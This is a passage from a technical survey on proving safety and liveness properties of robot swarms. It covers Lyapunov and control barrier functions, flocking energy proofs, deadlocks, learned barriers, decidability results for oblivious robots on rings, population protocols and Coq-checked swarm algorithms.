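The liveness half fails because *V* can keep falling while the robot moves away from its goal. If the same robot drives straight away from both points, it is *s* + 10 metres from the goal when it is *s* metres from the hazard, so *V* = (*s* + 10)/*s*. *V* is 6 at the start, 2 at 10 metres from the hazard, 1.1 at 100 metres and 1.01 at a kilometre, and it approaches 1 as the robot drives on.

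The conjecture does hold for a robot that starts closer to the goal than to the hazard. Then *c* is less than 1, and the robot can never be more than *cD*/(1 − *c*) from the goal, which is 10 metres when *c* = 0.5. This keeps the robot in a bounded region, so if a continuous controller makes *V* fall at every position except the goal, the usual Lyapunov argument proves both convergence and collision avoidance.

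Starting behind the hazard causes problems even when the robot reaches the goal. If the robot always moves in the direction in which *V* falls fastest, its path is an arc of a circle through the goal and the hazard. When it starts 2 metres behind the hazard and 10 centimetres to one side of the line through the goal and the hazard, that circle is about 240 metres across. The robot travels roughly 740 metres to reach a goal 12 metres away, and *V* falls throughout. The run formally satisfies liveness, but hardly anyone would accept such a long route.

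### Why a single smooth rule leaves some starts out

A better choice of *V* can't remove every bad start. Consider the possible starting positions that form a closed loop around a pillar, with the goal outside the loop. If one smooth control rule took a robot from each of these positions to the goal without touching the pillar, the loop would move without tearing, because a smooth rule keeps neighboring positions next to each other. The whole loop would end up in a small area around the goal, to one side of the pillar. But a loop around a pillar can't get there without being cut or passing through the pillar, so at least one starting position must fail.

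Koditschek and Rimon showed in 1990, as a general result, that a robot descending a smooth potential around several separate obstacles can stall at one or more points per obstacle, besides the goal. They also showed how to build potentials for which a randomly chosen starting position has zero probability of leading to a stall. Braun and Kellett later applied the same reasoning to a proposal for merging a Lyapunov function and a barrier function into one smooth function, and showed that no such function exists if the unsafe region is bounded.

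For one robot and one pillar, this exception is small because a slight disturbance normally pushes the robot off the bad line. But in a swarm, every robot is an obstacle to every other, and ten robots form 45 pairs. Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos proved collision avoidance and convergence together for several robots that move into a chosen formation. The loop argument implies that even such a result must exclude some starting arrangements if a single smooth rule controls the robots.

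They also considered what happens if the chosen formation is geometrically impossible. Under certain assumptions, the robots' velocities then converge to a common value, so an error in specifying the formation can make the robots flock. Flocking was not programmed explicitly, and a designer who wanted a stationary formation would consider it undesirable.

The loop argument doesn't apply to rules that aren't smooth, such as one that switches between passing on the left and passing on the right. It also doesn't apply to the containment swarm, because its headings are random. Either way, the designer loses the simple Lyapunov proof and has to show that switches or random choices don't keep undoing one another's progress.

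### Proving that a flock forms

The best-known Lyapunov proof for a large group concerns flocking. In 1986, Reynolds animated flocks on a computer with three informal rules: stay close to nearby flockmates, avoid colliding with them, and match their velocity. In *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems* (2004 report; 2006 journal article), Olfati-Saber turned these rules into forces and analysed the result.

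In his main algorithm, each robot adds up three accelerations. The first pushes it towards a preferred distance *d* from each neighbour, the second reduces the difference between its velocity and theirs, and the third pulls it towards a moving target whose position and velocity every robot knows.

The proof follows the group's total energy, measured relative to its centre:

*H* = *V* + *c*₁*J* + *K*

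*V* is the sum of the potential energies of all pairs of robots. *J* is half the sum of the robots' squared distances from the centre, and *c*₁ is the strength of the pull towards the target. *K* is the kinetic energy, half the sum of the squared velocities. Velocity matching and the pull towards the target's velocity both act like friction, so *H* falls whenever any robot moves relative to the centre.

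Since *H* never exceeds its starting value *H*₀, no robot can move further from the centre than √(2*H*₀/*c*₁). The friction makes all the velocities converge, and almost every run settles into a fixed formation. The proof holds for a group of any size and covers much of what an engineer would call the liveness of a flock.

The proof depends on the shared target, so it doesn't transfer to the containment swarm, which has none. Olfati-Saber found that without a shared target, groups of more than about ten robots most likely break into fragments, and his theorem for that case assumes that the group stays together. He also left two conjectures open, one of which is that the final formation is always connected.

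The method is sensitive to small changes in the controller. Dykhovychnyi and Panchenko (2023), in *Energy-efficient flocking with nonlinear navigational feedback*, replaced the linear pull towards the target with a nonlinear one. Their version has no obvious Lyapunov function because the system no longer loses energy in every case, so they had to develop a different method to prove that the motion settles down.

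### The theorem's condition on collisions

The same theorem also guarantees that no two robots ever collide, but only if the initial total energy *H*₀ is less than *c*\*, the potential energy of two robots at the same point. A collision would require a total energy of at least *c*\*, and the total never rises.

The threshold *c*\* is defined for one pair and stays fixed, whereas *H*₀ sums contributions from the whole group. In Olfati-Saber's potential, a pair at the preferred spacing has zero energy, but an out-of-range pair has a constant energy *h*₀. He shows that a perfectly spaced formation of *n* robots in the plane has at most 3*n* − 6 pairs in range. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in all, so at least (*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)/2 are out of range and contribute *h*₀ each.

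| Robots | Pairs out of range, at least | Energy from these pairs alone, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 21 *h*₀ |
| 40 | 666 | 666 *h*₀ |
| 100 | 4,656 | 4,656 *h*₀ |

Suppose that *c*\* is 50 times *h*₀. Thirteen robots in perfect formation have at least 45 pairs out of range, so their energy can be slightly below *c*\*. Fourteen have at least 55, so their energy exceeds *c*\* and the guarantee doesn't apply even before they move. Olfati-Saber simulated successful flocking with 40 to 150 agents, so a flock can work well even when it is far too large for the collision guarantee.

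Part of this growth comes from where the proof sets the zero of the potential, and a different choice could probably avoid much of it. The growth in kinetic energy is harder to avoid. A hundred robots moving at a given speed relative to the centre have ten times the kinetic energy of ten such robots. Because the proof uses only total energy, it can't rule out most of this energy ending up in a single pair, even though that may be extremely unlikely.

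Two details weaken the clause further. For larger values of *H*₀, the theorem limits how many pairs can collide, but the proof covers only simultaneous collisions, so more could follow later. Olfati-Saber also models robots as points, which collide only when their positions coincide. Real robots touch while their centres are still apart, where the potential is lower, so the energy threshold for a collision is lower too.

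### Stronger repulsion and its costs

One remedy is to make a collision require more energy. *Flocking control against the malicious agent* (2023) uses a potential whose height the designer sets above the swarm's initial energy. In theory, this works for any number of robots. But the initial energy depends on the whole swarm, so no robot can calculate it from its neighbours alone, and the designer may have to raise the potential whenever someone adds robots.

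A higher potential also needs stronger motors. A hundred 1-kilogram robots, all moving at 1 metre per second relative to the centre, have a total kinetic energy of 50 joules. If the potential has to rise by that amount over half a metre, the repulsive force must average 100 newtons, which would accelerate a robot at about ten times the acceleration of gravity. With ten robots, the acceleration would be about equal to that of gravity, which is still more than most wheeled robots can manage.

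Mathematicians can avoid the threshold altogether by using a force that grows without limit as two particles approach. *Sharp conditions to avoid collisions in singular Cucker-Smale interactions* (2016) proves that collisions never occur in a family of flocking models if the exponent that controls how steeply the interaction grows at short range is at least 2. For a related model, *Sparse Control of Multiagent Systems* (2016) reports that the group stays together and avoids collisions at any initial energy if the long-range attraction is strong enough, but only below an energy threshold if the attraction is weaker.

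Olfati-Saber deliberately kept his forces bounded, because real vehicles can't apply unlimited ones. Sensor noise is another reason to bound them. If repulsion grows as the inverse square of distance, a robot that is 30 centimetres from its neighbour but measures 20 pushes away more than twice as hard as it should. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) uses linear repulsion so that errors in measured positions don't cause sudden jumps in the command. Builders of real flocks may therefore prefer bounded repulsion, even though it gives the weaker theorem.

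### A separate guarantee for each pair

Barrier functions avoid the problem of pooled energy by treating each pair of robots separately. Borrmann, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt applied them to swarms in *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (2015). Wang, Ames and Egerstedt developed the method in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (2017).

In its simplest form, the method uses the function *h* = (distance between the two robots)² − *d*², where *d* is now the smallest distance allowed between them. *h* is positive while they are far enough apart and zero at the limit. The controller must keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −*γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant:

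d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

While *h* is large, the robots can approach each other quickly. As *h* shrinks, they must approach more slowly, and at *h* = 0 they cannot get any closer. The inequality implies that *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e^(−*γt*), which never reaches zero, so robots that start more than *d* apart stay more than *d* apart.

As with Lamport's invariant, the proof does not depend on how the robots reached their current state or what they are trying to do. A robot can therefore run any task controller and pass each command through a safety filter, a small optimisation that finds the command closest to the original that satisfies the inequality for every neighbour. Wang and colleagues tried this on wheeled robots with task controllers designed to cause collisions.

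A filter can make an unsafe controller safe without any information about the controller's goal. Liveness has no comparable add-on, because nothing can make a controller reach a goal that hasn't been specified.

The filter also needs no central computer, because each robot in a pair can take responsibility for half of the inequality. The safety proof still holds for the anchored robots that worried Winfield and colleagues. A robot with dead motors satisfies its half by standing still, so its neighbours need only satisfy theirs. Anchoring can therefore destroy a swarm's liveness without invalidating the safety proof, although the proof fails if a robot keeps driving despite its filter.

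### Two robots that never meet and never pass

The simplest failure of liveness involves two robots that meet head-on, each with a goal behind the other. Let the minimum distance *d* be 1 metre, *γ* be 1 per second, and each robot's preferred speed be 0.5 metres per second. Without the inequality, they would approach each other at 1 metre per second. At a distance *r*, the inequality limits this closing speed to (*r*² − 1)/(2*r*).

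| Distance between the robots | Highest closing speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.88 m/s |
| 2.41 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.095 m/s |
| 1.01 m | 0.010 m/s |

The filter first intervenes when the robots are 2.41 metres apart. Five seconds later they are 1.016 metres apart, and after another five seconds the gap is about 0.1 millimetres more than 1 metre. The filter changes each command as little as possible, and the smallest change that satisfies the inequality is to slow the robots along the line between them. This prevents a collision, but because neither robot turns aside, they never reach their destinations.

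Engineers call this a deadlock, although in the exact mathematics the robots never quite stop. The deadlock therefore has no first moment, and someone checking a log of the run could detect it only by using a deadline.

In open space, a slight misalignment breaks this deadlock. If the robots are already 1 metre apart but the line between them is tilted slightly from their direction of travel, the filter removes only the part of their motion that brings them closer, and they slide round each other. They are side by side after about 3 seconds with a sideways offset of 10 centimetres, and after about 7.6 seconds with an offset of 1 millimetre. The head-on deadlock is one of the rare bad starts implied by the loop argument, and real sensors and wheels are noisy enough to break it.

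Noise no longer helps when the same robots start at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for their centres to be a metre apart side by side. They will deadlock from every such starting position. More robots can arrive behind each of them and stop in turn, until the corridor is full of robots that satisfy every inequality. If the corridor leads to an exit, the proof that no robots collide still holds, but the filter has helped to create a swarm-level hazard by blocking an escape route.

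### Getting robots moving again

Wang and colleagues dealt with deadlocks by perturbing the robots' commands in a consistent way. If two robots that meet head-on both turn slightly to their own right, they move to opposite sides and can pass, but if one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and remain face to face. The perturbation works because the robots share a convention, which the designer has to supply in advance.

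The perturbed command goes through the same filter as any other, so the inequality still holds and the system stays safe. Liveness needs a new argument each time, because an escape from one deadlock may lead to another, or back to the same one. Robots can keep breaking out of a jam and re-forming it without finishing their job, even though they are never permanently stuck.

In the corridor, one robot has to back out, so the two must agree which goes first, perhaps by comparing identity numbers. Every robot queued behind the one that yields has to reverse too. A pair's progress can therefore depend on every robot in the queue, while its safety depends only on the two robots themselves.

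If ground robots can halt instantly, stopping all of them always satisfies the barrier inequalities, because the distances between them no longer change. The safety problem therefore has a solution in every state that is already safe. But stopped robots make no progress on their task, and a safety filter will stop them whenever it finds no other safe action. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so they lack this fallback.

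### What the robots must be able to sense and do

The simplest version of the proof assumes that robots can change velocity instantly. Borrmann and colleagues and Wang and colleagues accounted for limits on acceleration by including the braking distance in the barrier. Two robots closing at 1 metre per second, each able to brake at 1 metre per second squared, close another 0.25 metres before they stop. To stay at least 1 metre apart, they must therefore start braking by the time they are 1.25 metres apart. When a robot has several neighbours, the constraints can conflict so that no command satisfies them all. Wang and colleagues added a separate braking controller for such cases.

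A robot must also detect its neighbour early enough to brake. If its information about the other robot is 0.2 seconds old and they are closing at 1 metre per second, they may be 0.2 metres closer than it calculates. Adding this to the braking distance gives a minimum sensing range of 1.45 metres in this example. If the delay has no upper limit, no fixed margin can guarantee that the robots avoid a collision.

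Malik (2026), in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, studies faulty clocks as well as delays. Some barriers use a safety margin that changes with time, so a sudden clock correction can make the margin jump. In Malik's simulation of two robots crossing an intersection, setting a clock back by 0.9 seconds led to a crash. Malik proposes a fixed margin that does not depend on the clock. This margin raises the required distance between robots from 1 metre to 1.7 metres when each robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second and the look-ahead is 0.35 seconds. Malik reports no violations with this method in simulations of degraded networks.

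The figure of 1.7 metres is sound even without the general theorem behind it, because two robots at full speed can reduce the distance between them by at most 0.7 metres in 0.35 seconds. The theorem is less convincing, because it assumes that the rate at which any permitted command could reduce the distance shrinks to zero at the safety limit. This isn't true of two robots that are free to drive at each other.

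*A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety proof that allows for incomplete information. Each agent estimates the state of the whole system, and the barrier guarantees safety as long as the estimation errors stay below a threshold. An agent may leave the communication network to save energy, and it calculates a bound on its error to decide when to reconnect. The proof assumes linear dynamics and bounded noise. Wei and colleagues also reduce the growth in the number of calculations that depend on the network's layout from exponential to linear in the number of agents.

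The protocol was tested in simulation on four connected microgrids, which are small local power networks. A robot swarm would be much harder, because every agent keeps an estimate of the entire system, which grows with each robot added. A connected agent also needs the layout of every link in its part of the network, and few swarm robots have that much information.

### Learned barriers

A barrier is hard to work out by hand when robots have complicated dynamics or many neighbours, so some researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, train a barrier and a controller together. Each robot feeds them information about its own surroundings, so the same networks can run in a swarm of any size. The design also builds in geometric symmetries, so the networks don't have to relearn the same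 encounter for every direction of approach.

Training pushes the barrier network to give positive values to safe examples and negative values to unsafe ones, and penalises it whenever its value falls too fast. Bousias and colleagues state a lemma that robots starting in the barrier's safe set stay there, whatever the size of the swarm. But the lemma applies to a valid barrier, one that satisfies the inequality at every relevant state. Training enforces the inequality only on the states in the data, and even there only approximately.

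Direct Lyapunov Design, which used a grid of points, had the same weakness. A neural network can cover far more states than a lookup table, but in both cases the designer checks a finite number of states and infers the rest. To turn the lemma into a guarantee for a particular trained network, someone would have to verify that network over all the states in which it might operate.

Bousias and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method beats existing ones on safety and on the rate at which robots complete their tasks, and that it carries over to larger and denser swarms than those in training. These results are good reasons to prefer their method to the alternatives, but they only measure performance in the scenarios tested. The simulations could still have missed a collision in an unusual arrangement of robots.

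*Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju, 2025) combines a barrier proof for noise-free motion with a bound on the probability of a violation, derived from random simulations. It adds up the risks of all pairs of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the larger swarm needs a risk per pair 110 times smaller to keep the same total.

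The learned approach provides much less support for liveness. Bousias and colleagues train the controller to imitate a simple one that heads for the target but is adjusted to respect the barrier, and they expect this to produce progress towards the target. They also assume that the sensing range is large enough for the task to remain possible once a robot discovers an obstacle, which excludes cases where a robot finds a dead end too late. Their formal definition of liveness requires only that each robot gets arbitrarily close to its target at some time, so a robot that drives through its target and keeps going satisfies it.

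## Proofs for step-by-step algorithms on swarms of any size

Lyapunov and barrier proofs treat motion as continuous. Computer scientists usually model a swarm as a program that advances in separate steps, then ask whether an algorithm could prove its properties. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every input. People can still prove particular cases of an undecidable question, but no algorithm can settle them all. For memoryless robots on a ring, safety is decidable in two settings where reaching a goal is not. Much of that advantage comes from the role of the robots' starting positions in the safety question.

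### Robots that look, compute and move

Most of this research uses a model by Suzuki and Yamashita in which every robot repeats a cycle of looking at where the others are, computing where to go, and moving there. The robots all run the same program, remember nothing from earlier cycles, exchange no messages and share no sense of direction.

In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) placed a fixed number of these robots on a ring of positions. Each robot sees the gaps between successive robots around the ring. For example, with ten positions and robots at 1, 1, 4, 8 and 9, a robot at position 1 sees (3, 4, 1, 2, 0) when it looks clockwise. The program is an arithmetic condition on this list. If the clockwise list satisfies it, the robot moves one position clockwise, and if the anticlockwise list does, it moves one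 position anticlockwise. A robot that sees the same list both ways can't tell the directions apart, so if it moves, it may go either way.

The model has three kinds of timing. In synchronous rounds, all the robots complete a cycle together. In semi-synchronous rounds, any subset of them does. Asynchronous robots look and move at their own pace, so a robot may act on a view that is long out of date.

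A computer could in principle check every arrangement of robots on a ring of known size, because there are finitely many. Sangnier and colleagues wanted answers that cover every ring size at once.

### Why one step is enough for safety

For their safety question, the user supplies a formula that describes the bad arrangements, such as those with two robots on the same position. The algorithm is safe if, on a ring of any size, robots can never get from a good arrangement to a bad one.

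Suppose the robots can get from a good arrangement to a bad one in a thousand rounds. The arrangement just before the first bad one is good, so it is also a permitted start, and from it the robots reach a bad arrangement in one round. A tool therefore only has to look for failures that take one round. This is Lamport's invariant check, with "not bad" as the invariant.

Sangnier and colleagues write one round as an arithmetic formula in which the ring size is an unknown, then ask whether the formula has a solution. A solution is a ring size and an arrangement one round away from a collision. Whether a solution exists is decidable, and the problem is in NP, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

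Their question about goals is whether the robots can be arranged so that no run from that arrangement reaches the goal. Checking one round can't settle this, because the goal may be a million rounds away. They prove the question undecidable by making the robots' positions imitate a counter machine, a very simple computer that stores a few whole numbers. A tool that could always answer the robot question could also answer a question about counter machines already known to be undecidable.

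| Timing | Can good arrangements turn bad? | Is the goal out of reach from some start? |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | decidable, in NP | undecidable |
| Semi-synchronous | decidable, in NP | undecidable |
| Asynchronous | undecidable | undecidable |

The goal question is slightly weaker than liveness. A favourable answer shows that each start has at least one run that reaches the goal, whereas liveness requires every run to reach it. The two are equivalent in synchronous rounds when no robot confuses its directions, because each start then has only one run.

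### How much depends on the starting positions

A real swarm starts from a particular arrangement. Sangnier and colleagues remark that if this arrangement is given, simple changes to their proofs show that both questions are undecidable under all three timings. Going back one round no longer works, because the swarm may never reach the arrangement before the collision. Finding out whether it does can require following the robots through an arbitrarily long computation.

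The gap between safety and reaching a goal therefore depends on letting the robots start in any good arrangement. This is reasonable for memoryless robots, because designers often want them to work from anywhere. The one-round check is also useful for a swarm with a known start. If it finds no failure, the swarm is safe from every good start, including the real one, but any failure it does find may be a false alarm.

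An engineer can deal with a false alarm by proposing an invariant, a narrower condition that holds at the start, rules out the bad arrangements and remains true after every round. For synchronous and semi-synchronous robots, a tool can check any proposed invariant written in the same arithmetic. Finding a suitable invariant is undecidable, so no tool can always do it.

The one-round check doesn't work for asynchronous robots, even when they may start anywhere. The definition requires all of them to start ready to look, with no move pending. But just before a collision, a robot may be about to act on an outdated view, so that situation isn't a permitted starting state.

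The undecidability proof exploits this with 42 robots. Two stand on either side of a free position. The first looks at the initial arrangement, decides to move into the free position, and pauses. Seven others then simulate a counter machine. The remaining 33 never move and are there only to give every robot a different view. If the machine halts, the second robot looks and decides to move into the same position, then both robots complete their moves and collide. Otherwise, they never collide. Predicting whether they collide would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

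Safety becomes decidable again if the program lets at most one robot move in each arrangement. All three timings then lead to the same arrangements. Whether a program has this property is also decidable, so a designer can check before relying on it.

### When the number of robots varies

These results are for a fixed number of robots. *Population Protocols* (Esparza, 2021) surveys population protocols, which allow any number of identical agents. Each agent has a finite set of states, and random pairs of agents meet and change state according to a fixed table. The agents have no positions, so the number of agents in each state describes the whole swarm.

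Suppose that when two searching robots meet, one joins a queue, and when two queueing robots meet, one parks in a doorway. Two robots that both start out searching can never block the doorway, because after they meet, one is queueing and the other is still searching. Three robots can block it. Adding more robots never makes a bad outcome of this kind impossible, because the extra robots may take no part.

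Convergence, however, requires every robot to be in the right state, so an extra robot can prevent it. For example, if searching robots can dock only in pairs, four robots can all dock, but a fifth would be left over.

Petri nets and the equivalent vector addition systems make this difference precise. They represent a swarm as a list of counts. Each step adds or subtracts fixed amounts, and no count can fall below zero. Coverability is the question of whether the counts can reach at least certain values, such as one robot parked in the doorway. Reachability is the question of whether they can reach exact values, such as every robot docked and none anywhere else.

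Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks (2025), in *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems*, summarise the known complexity of coverability and reachability. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Reachability is Ackermann-complete, so the time and memory it needs in the worst case grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

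Most of the gap comes from spare agents. They can't invalidate a covering run, so a search can ignore them, and Rackoff proved in 1978 that if a bad state can occur, it can occur within a bounded number of steps. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) tightened his bound to match the known worst cases. The bound is roughly *n* raised to the power 2^*d*, where *d* is the number of counts and *n* is the size of the problem with its numbers written as tally marks. With *n* = 10 and the constants left out, that is 10⁸ steps for three counts and 10¹⁰²⁴ for ten. Even coverability soon becomes infeasible in the worst case, but the number of states matters more than the number of robots. For reachability, a search has to account for every spare agent, and the shortest run can be vastly longer.

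The doorway example is far easier than this worst case. A checker can list the states in which robots can begin, then keep adding any state that a meeting between robots in two listed states can produce. A large enough swarm can reach a point where every listed state holds as many robots as we choose. The doorway is therefore safe at every swarm size exactly when "parked in the doorway" never joins the list, which can grow at most once per state. The exponential bound applies to the general problem, in which the starting counts are given and steps may create or destroy agents.

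For population protocols, correctness means that with probability 1 all agents eventually settle on the right answer and keep it. Esparza first wondered in 2008 whether this was decidable. He, Ganty, Leroux and Majumdar proved in 2015 that it is decidable but as hard as Petri net reachability. Esparza attributes the difficulty partly to correctness being a liveness property, and says that liveness properties are harder to verify than safety properties. Random meetings between agents already provide the fairness that a liveness proof needs, so the remaining difficulty has another source.

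Designers can avoid most of this computation by restricting how agents interact. In an immediate-observation protocol, an agent changes state after observing another agent, whose state does not change. If one agent can make the change, so can every other agent in the same state, which again makes spare agents harmless. *Verification of Immediate Observation Population Protocols* (Esparza, 2018) showed that exponential memory is enough to check correctness for this class, and later work reduced this to polynomial memory. Checking convergence of an immediate-observation protocol therefore takes less memory, in the worst case, than checking coverability in an arbitrary Petri net.

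In *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017) found another manageable class of protocols, in which every run eventually stops changing. Protocols in this class can compute everything that population protocols in general can, and the team's software was the first to prove automatically that such a protocol reaches agreement from all of its infinitely many starting configurations. But many of the fastest protocols fall outside the class. A later version of the tool instead searches for invariants and decreasing quantities, both of which a machine can check for population protocols.

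### Forming a pattern from local views

Undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular swarm works. In *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots*, Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2018) set out to prove both properties that Winfield and colleagues had named. Their robots have to arrange themselves into a chosen pattern without memory, identities or radio, and without knowing how many of them there are.

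In the version they analyse, each robot senses which of the eight grid positions around it are occupied. It always has at least one neighbour, so there are 255 possible local views. The designer lists the views that robots have in the finished pattern. A robot with one of these views stays where it is, and any other robot moves at random if it has a safe move.

A move is safe if it takes the robot to an empty position that it can sense, and if the robot and all its previous neighbours stay connected to one another. If only one robot moves at a time, the proof of safety is short, because only the moving robot could cause a collision or a split, and none of its permitted moves does. The argument works for any number of robots, even if someone adds or removes some during the run, provided the swarm stays connected.

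The proof of liveness is much longer. It first requires that at least one robot can move in every arrangement except the finished pattern. The designer then checks that every local view can turn into every desired one through moves by the robot itself or its neighbours. Further conditions ensure that some robot can eventually leave its place without disconnecting its neighbours. This robot can travel around the outside of the group to any open position, and its arrival sets resting robots moving. As a result, no cycle can trap the swarm permanently, and some sequence of moves leads to the pattern from every connected start.

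The robots won't necessarily follow such a sequence, but random moves give them some chance of doing so. A connected swarm of a given size has finitely many arrangements, so some number *m* of well-chosen moves is enough to complete the pattern from any of them. Let *q* be the smallest probability, over all these arrangements, that random choices complete the pattern within *m* moves. After *k* stretches of *m* moves, the probability that the pattern still hasn't formed is at most (1 − *q*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, though possibly very slowly.

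| Assumption | No collisions | No split | Pattern forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swarm starts connected | not needed | needed | needed |
| Robots can tell whether a neighbour is moving, and wait if it is | needed | needed | needed |
| The swarm has exactly as many robots as the pattern | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Only the finished pattern leaves every robot at rest | not needed | not needed | needed |
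| Robots share a compass direction | not needed | not needed | needed for some patterns |
| Random choices eventually produce the right moves | not needed | not needed | needed |

The fourth assumption takes a lot of computation to check because it concerns the whole pattern. With ten resting views, there are 48,620 ways to assign views to nine robots, about 212 million for 30 robots and over four trillion for 100, not counting the different ways to place the robots. Coppola and colleagues rule out many of these assignments early, but acknowledge that the problem remains.

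They also tried removing moves to make the swarm faster. This can't make a safe set of moves unsafe, because every remaining move was already safe, but it can destroy liveness. Two of the restricted versions formed triangles much sooner, but with the same restrictions six robots kept reshuffling and never formed a hexagon, as the proof's conditions had predicted.

Coppola and colleagues then simulated robots that move continuously and choose for themselves when to act. Four robots formed a triangle in all 50 trials, and nine did so in 49. In the remaining trial, two robots that couldn't see each other started to move at almost the same time. They came into view of each other and adjusted their positions, and the swarm split when two robots that linked parts of it drifted beyond their sensors' 1.6-metre range.

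This was a safety failure, caused by the proof's assumption that only one robot in the whole swarm moves at a time. The robots could only approximate this, because each can check only its neighbours. The failure was the only unsafe manoeuvre among thousands, but one failure in 50 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about one in ten trials.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A hand proof with this many cases may contain mistakes. In a proof assistant such as Coq, people write the proof in a formal language and a small trusted core of the program checks every step. Pactole is a Coq library for look-compute-move robots. A proof in Pactole can cover any number of robots and continuous space, but people have to find the argument themselves.

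Pactole supports proofs of liveness. *Certified Universal Gathering in R² for Oblivious Mobile Robots* (2016) gives a checked proof that memoryless robots in the plane all meet at one point in semi-synchronous rounds. The proof excludes starts in which the robots are evenly divided between two points, because gathering from there is impossible. In that position, both groups see the same thing and so follow the same instruction. If it sends each group exactly to the other's point, they swap places whenever all the robots are activated together. If it sends them anywhere else, activating one group at a time keeps them apart. Both schedules keep activating every robot, but the groups never meet. Pactole can also certify impossibility results like this one. *Certified Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant Mobile Robots* (Auger, Bouzid and colleagues, 2013) does so for swarms with too many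 hostile robots.

*Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues, 2021) applies Pactole to a more practical task. A drone follows a search team through a disaster area, and a chain of other drones relays its signal to a base, which launches more drones as the chain grows. No two drones may occupy the same point, and the chain must never break. Both requirements are safety properties in the formal sense, as coherence is for the containment swarm.

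Balabonski and colleagues developed the program and its proof together, which exposed a hazard. When the chain shortens, drones that get too close to others have to withdraw. A drone that was following one of them could then have no other drone within range. The chain would break even though every drone had run its program correctly. They therefore gave each drone a light that warns others when it may be about to withdraw, so they can follow a different neighbour.

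Attempts at proof can therefore reveal unforeseen swarm failures, but only those that violate a property someone has already written down.

The collision proof uses *D*, the furthest a drone can fly in one round. Each drone gives way to lower-numbered drones and moves only to a point more than 2*D* from all of them. A lower-numbered drone can fly at most *D* in the same round, so the two end up more than *D* apart. If the higher-numbered drone stays put, a lower-numbered drone can reach it only from within *D*, and the higher-numbered drone withdraws when a lower-numbered one is that close.

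The Coq proof of this property took about 1,000 lines. The proofs of the unbroken chain and three supporting invariants took nearly 4,000, and auxiliary results brought the total to about 10,500. Proving a safety property of the whole chain therefore took considerably more work than proving one about pairs, even in the same swarm.

The theorem also requires drones to see further than seven times *D*, act in synchronous rounds and land exactly where they intended. The base must never run out of drones, so a shortage during a long rescue would remove the guarantee when the chain needed to grow.

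### Errors in published algorithms

Formal tools have found enough mistakes in this literature to justify the effort. Sangnier and colleagues used an automatic solver to check a 2010 algorithm meant to let robots explore a ring forever without colliding. In synchronous rounds, the version for three robots was safe on every ring with more than ten positions. In a second version, the number of robots determines the size of the ring. The solver confirmed that this version was safe with six robots but found collisions with 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12. The original publication had excluded only the five-robot case.

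The solver found collisions quickly, but it took much longer when the algorithm was correct and hadn't finished the 11-robot case after ten minutes. Exploration also requires the robots to visit every position again and again, which is a liveness property that the method can't check.

*A methodology to design distributed algorithms for mobile entities* (2020) reports that Doan and colleagues used model checking, an exhaustive search through a model's states, to find imperfections or missing cases in another published algorithm. It also describes an algorithm that turned out to be inaccurate, which its authors tried to repair before giving up. *Using Model Checking to Formally Verify Rendezvous Algorithms for Robots with Lights* (2019) reports that the bugs found by model checking were usually in the asynchronous setting. That fits the 42-robot construction, since people checking a proof by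 hand can easily overlook a robot that acts on an old view.

### Noise, bodies and drones that leave the model

The look-compute-move model normally assumes that robots have perfectly accurate vision with unlimited range, as *Unreliable Sensors for Reliable Efficient Robots* (2021) points out. Coppola and colleagues limited the range but left noise and false readings to future work. In their swarm, a robot that misses a neighbour may drive into it, and one that detects a nonexistent neighbour may treat it as a link between two real ones, move away and split the swarm.

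Such errors probably do more lasting damage to safety than to liveness. A false reading that sends a robot the wrong way delays the pattern, but the robots have no memory to corrupt, and the proof covers any connected starting arrangement. Once the readings are accurate again, the guarantee of progress therefore applies from wherever the robots are, as long as they are still connected. Accurate readings can't undo a collision, though, and a swarm that has split in open space may never reunite.

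The checked proof about drones treats them as points, as Olfati-Saber's theorem does, and compares their positions only at the ends of rounds. The margins around each drone probably prevent many of the crashes that this definition of a collision misses, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

Withdrawn drones disappear from the model. Balabonski and colleagues allow any method of removal, such as a change of altitude. The collision property applies only to drones still in service, so every invariant in the proof would still hold if two withdrawn drones crashed into each other and fell on the search team.

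## Guarantees when some robots are faulty or hostile

The proofs about flocks, patterns and drones all assume that every robot follows its program. A Byzantine robot may do anything, because a part has broken or an attacker controls it. A safety proof then has to cover every message that robot might send, and a liveness proof has to show that nothing it does can block the others forever. The guarantees cover only the normal robots, since a Byzantine robot may refuse to join the ring.

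Such proofs usually also assume a limit, written F, on the number of hostile robots. Without a limit, a normal robot might receive only false information and have no way to detect it.

### Five robots agree on a speed

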